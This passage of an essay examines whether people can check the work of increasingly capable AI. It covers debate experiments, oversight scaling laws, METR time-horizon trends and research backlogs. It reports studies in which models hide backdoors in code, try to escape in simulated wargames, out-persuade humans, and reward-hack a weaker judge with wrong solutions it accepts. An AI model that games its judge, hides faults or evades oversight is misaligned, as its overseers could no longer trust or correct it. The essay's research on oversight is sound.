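Wentworth's post disputes the premise of this work, that people can generally check solutions easily. He attributes this view to Christiano, one of the three inventors of debate, and considers it completely wrong. He thinks that if he picked an object in his house at random, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find faults that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. Buyers don't notice these faults, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects the same problem when people hand over difficult work to AI without knowing what to look for.

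Even the factoring example works only in one direction. Anyone can make a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two large primes, but someone who receives only the product has no easy way to check that property short of factoring it. Similarly, a programmer can write a program that is certain to stop, but no general method can decide whether any given program will stop. Checking is easy in these cases only if the maker also hands over evidence, such as the two primes.

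People who side with Christiano reply that the buyer can insist on that evidence. A good reviewer who can't follow a piece of code sends it back and asks for a simpler version. People also don't need the best refrigerator to benefit from buying one, and civilisation depends on people relying on others for nearly everything.

The disagreement is partly about what people have to check. Someone can show that a program has a security hole by breaking into it, but showing that it has none requires ruling out every possible attack. Debate is meant to turn the second problem into the first by requiring the opponent to name a particular fault. It would help with some of Wentworth's household goods, since a rival manufacturer has an incentive to explain the competing product's faults.

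Formal proof would help less when people don't know what they want. A commenter on the post imagines an AI that proves mathematically that one refrigerator is best by the buyer's own long-term values. The buyer couldn't check the proof because they don't understand their own values well enough to tell whether it describes them correctly. Lean has the same weakness, since a person has to decide whether the formal statement means what they intended. Mathematicians can usually do this for a conjecture, but nobody can write down a formal definition of a good pension system.

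### Success rates when the overseer is weaker

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how success at checking depends on the capability gap. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a usually stronger opponent called Houdini. They had AI models play both roles against one another and used the Elo formula from chess to rate each model separately as Guard and as Houdini.

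They then related these ratings to each model's general ability, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots based on people's preferences. In their model, a player's skill at a particular game stays flat until its general ability reaches some minimum *g*₁, rises in a straight line up to *g*₂, and then stays flat again:

skill = *E*₁ + α(*g* − *g*₁) for *g* between *g*₁ and *g*₂

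Here *g* is general ability, *E*₁ is the skill of a player that can't really play the game, and α is how many points of skill each point of general ability adds. The upper limit is easiest to see in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw and extra intelligence doesn't help.

Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to study oversight in stages, in which a trusted AI checks a slightly stronger one, which then counts as trusted and checks a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose a game gives the Guard a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game. Against an opponent 400 points stronger, the Guard wins half the time. With one AI halfway between them, the Guard at each stage is effectively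 200 points ahead and wins 76 percent of the time, so both stages succeed 58 percent of the time. With four stages, each Guard wins 85 percent of the time, but all four succeed only 52 percent of the time. Adding stages helps only up to a point, because each one is another chance to fail.

The table gives the model's predicted success rates when the strongest AI is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability and the number of stages is optimal.

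| Game | What the overseer has to do | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret enemy in a group by talking and voting | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault that another AI has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites debate as having the highest success rate of the four games, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games. At this gap, the model predicts that debate does less than two percentage points better than guessing. Engels and colleagues also found that success generally falls further as the strongest AI gets stronger.

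These rates are predictions from straight lines fitted to games between AI models of 2024 and 2025, and no human took part as an overseer. Researchers had also told the Houdinis to behave badly. The figures therefore can't show how well a team of human experts would do against a particular AI today. They are better evidence that the result depends heavily on the task, so if people can check an AI well in one field, that is little reason to expect they can in another.

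### Debates with human judges

The experiments with people are more encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose by 6.9 percent after they read a debate between two AIs, and fell by 1.3 percent after they consulted a single AI that argued for one answer.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent experiment. The researchers recruited 507 people as judges and chose ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules). They arranged the groups so that about half the judges started with a false belief about the subject. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably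 also accept a false statement about how the United States regulated them in the 1970s. The judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

Among 92 judges who read debates, accuracy rose from 41.3 percent (38 right answers) to 57.6 percent (53). Among people who questioned a single AI adviser instead, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. Debate clearly helped people who had been misled, but guessing would score 50 percent, and with 92 judges the 57.6 percent figure could easily be off by ten points. When the researchers added people from another part of the study who had also read debates, 61.3 percent were right. This is better than guessing, but more than a third of the judges still chose the false statement.

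More confident judges were more often right. Among the quarter or so who rated their confidence at 85 out of 100 or higher, 75 percent had chosen the true statement. The researchers also got better results by pooling the answers of small groups and giving more weight to confident judges. The accuracy of these pooled answers rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Letting people talk to one another after reading the debate did not improve accuracy.

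Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that persuasive techniques moved the verdicts of 369 judges by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

Debate can also help train an AI when the judge is a weaker AI. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted its solution. Eventually it produced wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When a second copy of the model criticised each solution before the verdict, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent for a model trained on the correct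 answers.

The debates worked only after the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers. The two sides were copies of the same AI, but equal ability wasn't enough to make the contest fair, because the judge's weaknesses also have to affect both sides equally. The researchers could detect the unfairness only because they had the correct answers. For a question that nobody can answer independently, it would be much harder to tell whether a critic keeps winning because it is right.

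### When the answer key is wrong

Tests of AI usually depend on people who know the answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from experts in different areas of theoretical physics. One is to calculate the rate at which axions, which are hypothetical particles, turn into light inside a solid. A world expert could typically solve a problem in their own area in about a day or less. Nearly every problem has a numerical answer that nobody could guess, so a program can grade the answer without judging the reasoning.

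OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone with internet access, solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of under $3. Its score was lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. They asked the experts who had written those problems to look again, and the experts found subtle mistakes in their own solutions. After the experts corrected these, all of those answers turned out to be right.

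*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) also reports that experts who re-graded well-known physics tests found broken evaluations. Such errors matter more as AI gets better. If an answer key has four mistakes in 50 questions, an AI that makes no mistakes scores 92 percent, while one that makes the same four mistakes scores 100 percent. People who trusted the key would prefer the worse AI.

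The experts could correct the answer key because they were able to solve the problems themselves. Rechecking a problem meant going back over a day's work, and a different answer gave them a reason to do it, much as Axiom's agents led mathematicians back to an error from 1986. Fewer people would have rechecked a problem that took an expert a year, and if no human could solve the problem, there would have been no answer key to correct.

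Answer keys also exist for only part of what physicists do. Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a definite answer comes late in research, after somebody has chosen a theory, found an interesting question about it and put that question in a form that can be calculated. They think current AI systems are much weaker at these earlier stages, although they can't measure this. An AI that became better than people at choosing questions would be harder to recognise than one that became better at answering them.

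### A second AI as the rival expert

Goldman's novice could compare two experts who disagree. People who depend on an AI can ask a second AI, which is quicker and cheaper than finding a second doctor. If the two AIs give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one is wrong, so a person who understands neither answer can still see that the question needs more work.

Agreement between AIs is much weaker evidence, because AIs that learned from the same books and papers are not independent in the way Goldman required. Two AIs that are each right nine times in ten will both be wrong on one question in 100 if their mistakes are unrelated, but on at least five in 100 if half of each one's mistakes come from shared blind spots.

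Carro and colleagues saw something similar in panels of seven AI judges. The researchers had told some judges on each panel to hold a false belief, and the judges discussed each question after reading a debate. In panels made up of copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9 to 48.1 percent after discussion, a change that could be due to chance. Accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 percent in panels that mixed models from different companies and had judges play people of different backgrounds. Judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones in the uniform panels, and wrong answers more often than correct ones in the mixed panels.

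This is a problem for debate because the simplest way to get two equally strong debaters is to copy one AI, and copies are the least independent advisers possible. The rules force them to disagree, so they will attack each other's weak arguments, but neither can raise an objection that their shared training has left them unable to think of.

Using AIs from different companies avoids some of this, but one of them is usually stronger. In TheoPhysEval, four other AI systems solved 46, 34, 27 and 21 of the problems when they had internet access, and Astra had solved every problem that any of them solved. A physicist who sided with one of the others against Astra would therefore have been wrong every time, even on the problem that Astra missed. If people knew in advance which AI was strongest, they could trust that one, but a second opinion is supposed to make such deference unnecessary.

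A weaker AI can still be useful as a critic if it finds a fault that a person can see for themselves. It doesn't need to be able to solve a problem to notice that a solution divides by zero. But if an AI defends a pension plan it has proposed with arguments that officials can't follow, and a rival AI attacks the plan with arguments they can't follow either, the officials have to choose between two experts by how well each one argues, as Goldman's novice did at first. The novice could at least ask other experts, some of them human, which of the two they respected.

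## How far and how fast the gap can grow

Engels and colleagues found that checking an AI generally gets harder as its lead over the overseer grows, so it matters whether that lead has a limit. The lead could grow without limit if the AI keeps improving at a task without ever reaching the best possible performance, or if its speed advantage over the overseer keeps growing.

### Tasks with a best possible performance

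A chess program that played perfectly could not extend its lead. Other tasks have a limit because nobody can know enough to do better. No forecaster, however intelligent, will call a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run.

Most events are harder to predict than an eclipse and easier to predict than a coin toss. Forecasters often measure their accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Suppose that, on all the evidence anyone could have, each event in a set has a 70 percent chance. A perfect forecaster would say 70 percent every time and score 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 on average. A forecaster who always says 60 percent would score 0.22, so no AI, however intelligent, could beat that forecaster by more than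 0.01 on average on these questions.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people already perform close to the limit of what is possible in some important tasks. They accept that AI is far better than people at chess, but think few real-world tasks are like chess. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially if the people worked in teams and had simple software. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

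If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will not become much better at forecasting than the best human forecasters, people could give up AI forecasts and lose little accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025 it reported a Brier score of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI, and projected that AI would match the superforecasters around November 2026, give or take a year. That would be consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but they would be wrong if AI then became much more accurate than the superforecasters.

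Small differences in accuracy can be worth a lot of money. Suppose a betting market charges 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if an event happens, and the true chance is 70 percent. Someone who knows this makes an average profit of 10 cents per ticket, or about 17 percent. A bank whose rivals had such forecasts would find it very expensive to do without them, even if its own forecasters were nearly as accurate.

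Narayanan and Kapoor's view of persuasion now looks less secure. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reported that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The canvassers raise donations for a living, so trained people are not near the limit of what is possible at that job.

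Narayanan and Kapoor had partly answered this in advance. Their prediction was about getting people to act against their own interests, so their essay discounted earlier experiments in which AI persuaded people to give up a small bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. But the broader result matters more for someone who depends on an AI's advice. People who can't check an answer often have to judge it by how convincing the explanation is, and that becomes a worse guide if the AI can make almost anything convincing.

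### A lead that nobody can measure

Hackenburg and colleagues could measure the AI's lead because they could count the money. In many other fields, people score an AI by how often it agrees with experts. Manheim argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that this stops working once the AI is better than the experts.

He asks the reader to imagine testing chess programs in 1970 by having grandmasters grade their moves. This would have worked for decades, because the programs were worse than the grandmasters. By the late 1990s it would have started to fail, because the moves grandmasters preferred were not always the ones that won. Chess players avoided this problem by having programs play one another, but cancer diagnoses can't be tested that way.

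Suppose radiologists find 50 cancers in 1,000 scans, and an AI flags the same 50 patients plus ten others whose cancers no human can see yet. If the radiologists' verdicts are the answer key, the AI is scored as having raised ten false alarms. Physicists could correct TheoPhysEval's answer key by rechecking their own work, but radiologists who looked at the ten scans again would still see nothing. A year later, any radiologist can see the ten cancers, but somebody has to go back and check, and Manheim doubts that anyone would.

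Self-driving cars are easier to judge because people count accidents. But Manheim thinks people could still fail to notice if the cars became much better drivers than humans. The cars have to obey the speed limit, so nobody finds out whether they would still be safe at much higher speeds.

Manheim is most worried about treatment. If an AI recommends a drug that doctors consider wrong for a patient, they will refuse to prescribe it and never learn that it would have worked. I think he underrates clinical trials, which can compare the AI's choices with the doctors' even if nobody understands the AI's choices. But someone has to be willing to test a treatment that the experts think is a mistake.

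Without such tests, people couldn't tell whether an AI had reached the limit of a task or was still pulling ahead, or how much they would lose by going back to human experts.

### What a time horizon measures

Researchers have tried to measure how quickly AI is improving by asking how long a task it can handle. The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve has the same shape as the one behind Elo ratings:

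chance of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *k* sets how quickly the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon *h* is the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. If *h* is 27 hours and *k* is 1, the AI completes 90 percent of three-hour tasks and 80 percent of tasks just under seven hours long.

A horizon of 27 hours refers to how long the tasks take people. The AI is usually several times faster at the tasks it completes. METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and a computer can mark most of them automatically, so the horizon doesn't show that the AI can do half of all the work that takes people 27 hours. The people who set the times are new to each project, so someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

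Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

### One doctorate, seventeen doublings

A doctorate takes about five years. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double nearly 17 times in that time, growing about 100,000-fold. AI would then be able to do tasks that take a person 2.8 million hours, or 1,400 years of full-time work. That is five times the labour that went into the physics experiment Hardwig described.

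How far the gap grows depends heavily on the doubling time. The table shows growth over five years under several of METR's published estimates of the doubling time, all for the 50 percent horizon.

| Doubling time | Where the estimate comes from | Doublings in five years | Horizon multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's original long-run trend | 8.6 | 380 |
| 3.6 months | METR, November 2026 | 16.7 | 104,000 |
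| 89 days | METR, January 2026, models since 2024 | 20.5 | 1.5 million |

The last figure comes from METR (2026), which had estimated 109 days for the same period before it changed its set of tasks. Replacing some of the tasks can therefore change a five-year projection by more than a factor of ten.

Even the slowest of these rates would be a problem for training experts. In the five years a student might spend learning a field, the length of tasks AI could do would grow 380-fold. People have never had to train experts to meet a standard that rose so quickly.

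### Why the trend may not hold

A tenfold increase in time horizon is a bigger achievement at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fithian sees no reason to assume that tasks far longer than about 30 hours will follow the pattern of shorter ones.

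Long tasks are also hard to measure, because somebody has to do them. In January 2026 METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 long tasks, and in May it warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted on 14 January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she called that prediction much too conservative, because METR had already estimated 12 hours for a new model. But the plausible range for that estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original prediction, although METR used harder tasks, so the two may not be comparable.

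The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounts for people who failed the tasks or worked unusually fast or slowly. A consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. But if every horizon is wrong by the same factor, the doubling time doesn't change. It changed by less than 10 percent in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. The one error he could not test for would arise if METR had given the hardest tasks to its strongest people.

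A more serious doubt concerns real work, which rarely comes with clear instructions or automatic marking. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's staff use AI agents in their research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, without help, the agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. That suggests a horizon of a few hours, compared with 27 hours on METR's tests. The agents did well at checking on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models.

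Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the same comparison at 80 percent reliability and finds a far bigger difference. He calculates that benchmark scores implied the leading models of 1 September could handle 26.7-hour tasks. The figures from inside the companies were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Part of this difference may come from tasks that nobody could do. If a quarter of the tasks that employees hand over are impossible as described, no agent can succeed 80 percent of the time. This objection, which Naam discusses, matters less at 50 percent reliability, where the horizon on real work still seems to be roughly a tenth of the horizon on METR's tests. If the horizon on real work were also doubling every 3.6 months, it would be only about a year behind. Naam's stronger point is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between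 June and October than the forecasts implied.

METR has started to test AI on work that is hard to grade. Its staff asked AI systems to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One reason is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and programming. It is much harder to use for choosing a research direction, which may take years to produce results. But AI is improving on hard-to-grade work too. METR placed the newest models slightly above its threshold for designing evaluations, and those of a year earlier clearly below it.

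### Whether AI will speed up its own development

The trend could also get steeper. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to models trained to reason through a problem before answering. A forum post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing and could no longer grow so fast. The post put the pace at about tenfold a year. A doubling every 3.6 months is the same pace, so the slowdown had not appeared by November.

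I. J. Good argued that machines would design better machines, and people can now look for evidence of this in company records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on one such investigation. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that AI at Anthropic was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR concluded that AI's own contribution to the research probably caused most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Before publication, however, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

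In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) breaks the feedback into three stages: better AI does more research work, the extra work produces more research progress, and that progress produces better AI. He thinks the second stage is the most likely to weaken, because researchers also need computers to run their experiments. If half of a project's time goes on experiments that only more computers could shorten, even an AI that did everything else instantly would at most double the project's speed. Davidson says the doubling METR found rules out the strongest claims about such limits, but that the limits could still take effect later.

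### When results arrive faster than people can absorb them

How much people have to learn depends on how many results arrive and how long people need to understand each one. A longer time horizon doesn't in itself add to this. If an AI spends the equivalent of 1,400 years on a problem and its answer fits on one page, the page may be easy to understand.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, which according to Quanta Magazine included two different proofs of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Suppose a team of specialists needs one month to absorb one result well enough to explain and extend it, and that 100 teams worldwide are free to do so. One month is a guess, but nine mathematicians spent at least eleven days on the short unit distance proof, and one person would need five months just to read the readable version of the Riemann proof.

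Under these assumptions, the teams would finish the October release in 377/100 ≈ 3.8 months, by late January 2027. If no more results arrived, they would then have caught up.

If a release of the same size came out every month, the teams would absorb 100 results a month and fall behind by 277. After a year the backlog would be 3,324 results, and a new result would wait 33 months before a team started on it. After five years the backlog would be 16,620, and the wait would be almost 14 years. To keep up, mathematicians would need 377 teams, or each existing team would have to absorb a result in eight days.

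In the model, the backlog forms even if AI stops improving, because a steady 377 results a month is enough to create it. The cost of producing those results is unlikely to prevent this. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) describes a trial called First Proof, in which AI systems attempted ten unpublished research problems at a computing cost of tens to hundreds of dollars each. A month of a specialist team's time costs far more.

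Tao expects the same kind of backlog at every stage after a proof appears. Proofs will pile up faster than people can verify them, verified proofs faster than anyone can write them up properly, and written ones faster than volunteer referees can read them. There will also be too many published proofs for mathematicians to work into textbooks. Speeding up one stage then only moves the backlog to a later one. If a field could verify 377 results a month but referee only 100 and work only 20 into its textbooks, just 20 a month would reach the next generation of students.

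People don't have to absorb everything. Mathematicians already ignore most new papers. If 100 teams picked the most important 100 results each month and the other 277 were minor, the field might lose very little. Skipping results works less well if new results build on old ones. A team that skipped last month's results may have to go back to them before it can understand this month's, so each item takes longer and the backlog grows faster than in the simple model. People also have to choose which results matter, and they can't do that reliably for results they haven't understood. Tao thinks AI could help by filtering out papers that are incoherent or that don't credit earlier work, but he doesn't think it can replace human referees.

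### A conference with twice as many papers

Theoretical computer science already shows signs of strain. STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, received about 800 submissions for each of its last two editions. The public list for the 2027 edition had 1,665 in November 2026. If every paper needs three reviewers, that means about 5,000 reviews instead of 2,400.

The increase came despite new rules meant to limit it. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee limits each author to five submissions, publishes every submission with its authors' names, and requires a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

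The figures show that the number of papers in a field can double much faster than the number of qualified reviewers, which grows only as quickly as universities train them. They don't show whether reviewers are doing a worse job, or how many of the extra papers AI wrote. Some authors may have become more productive.

The video rule is a sensible response to the backlog because it moves some of the work of understanding a result from reviewers to authors. If it works, every paper will arrive with at least one person who can explain it. It would also slow submissions, since authors would have to learn what their AI had done before submitting.

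### Can people learn faster?

In the backlog model, people always need a month per result. AI might shorten that time by explaining its results well. In First Proof, expert referees judged the exposition as well as the mathematics, and seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that needed no more than minor revisions. Tao expects AI's explanations to improve considerably.

Tao also thinks an explanation can be too polished. A person writing a proof usually reveals the difficult parts by apologising, changing notation or proving a small point with unusual care, and the reader learns where to slow down. AI tends to make every step look equally easy, so its text can be easy to read but hard to learn from. Jean Bourgain's papers frustrated Tao badly when he was young, but he says that struggling through them taught him how Bourgain thought. AI explanations also leave out the false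 starts, which often help a reader see why a method works.

The evidence for tutoring is better. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial with 194 students in a Harvard physics course. Each student learned one topic at home with an AI tutor and another in a class built around group problem-solving. The median score rose from 2.75 before the lessons to 4.5 with the AI tutor and 3.5 with the class, so students gained more than twice as much from the tutor. They also spent less time with the tutor, a median of 49 minutes compared with 60 in class.

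This is a large effect, and the comparison was with good teaching. But the lessons covered introductory physics, and the students took the test immediately afterwards. The researchers had also given the tutor worked solutions written by experts, and no such solutions exist for a result that no person understands yet.

AI help can also make people learn less. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more of the practice problems correctly, but scored 17 percent worse on a later exam without it than students who had never had it. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did 127 percent better in practice, but about the same in the exam as those without AI. The students who did worse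 had apparently relied on the chatbot instead of working through the problems themselves, and researchers with a backlog would be under pressure to do the same.

People could also try to improve their brains, but drugs have done little so far. Roberts and colleagues (2020) combined trials of stimulants in healthy adults and found that modafinil improved performance by 0.12 standard deviations, which would move someone from the 50th percentile to the 55th. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) would move them to the 58th.

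Genetic selection might do more, but much later. Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2014 that parents who chose the most promising of ten embryos could raise their child's IQ by about 11 points. Karavani and colleagues, using the genetic scores available in 2019, put the gain at about 2.5 points. A child born in 2027 would be unlikely to start a doctorate before the late 2040s.

Brain implants come closest to Deutsch's idea that people could use added hardware to think faster. So far they have restored abilities that people had lost. In 2023 Willett and colleagues reported that a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly used an implant to produce 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. Nobody has shown that an implant can help a healthy person understand a proof faster.

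If better explanations and tutoring together doubled the speed at which people absorb results, the 100 teams would get through 200 a month. With 377 arriving, the backlog would still grow by 177 a month. If AI's output doubled every 3.6 months, as its time horizon has been doing, doubling human learning speed once would offset only 3.6 months of growth.

AI tutors will presumably keep improving, so learning speed might double more than once. But students still have to do some of the thinking, and the Turkish experiment suggests that they learn less when AI does it for them. If a specialist needs at least a week to understand each result, 100 specialists can absorb at most about 430 results a month between them, however good their tutor is.
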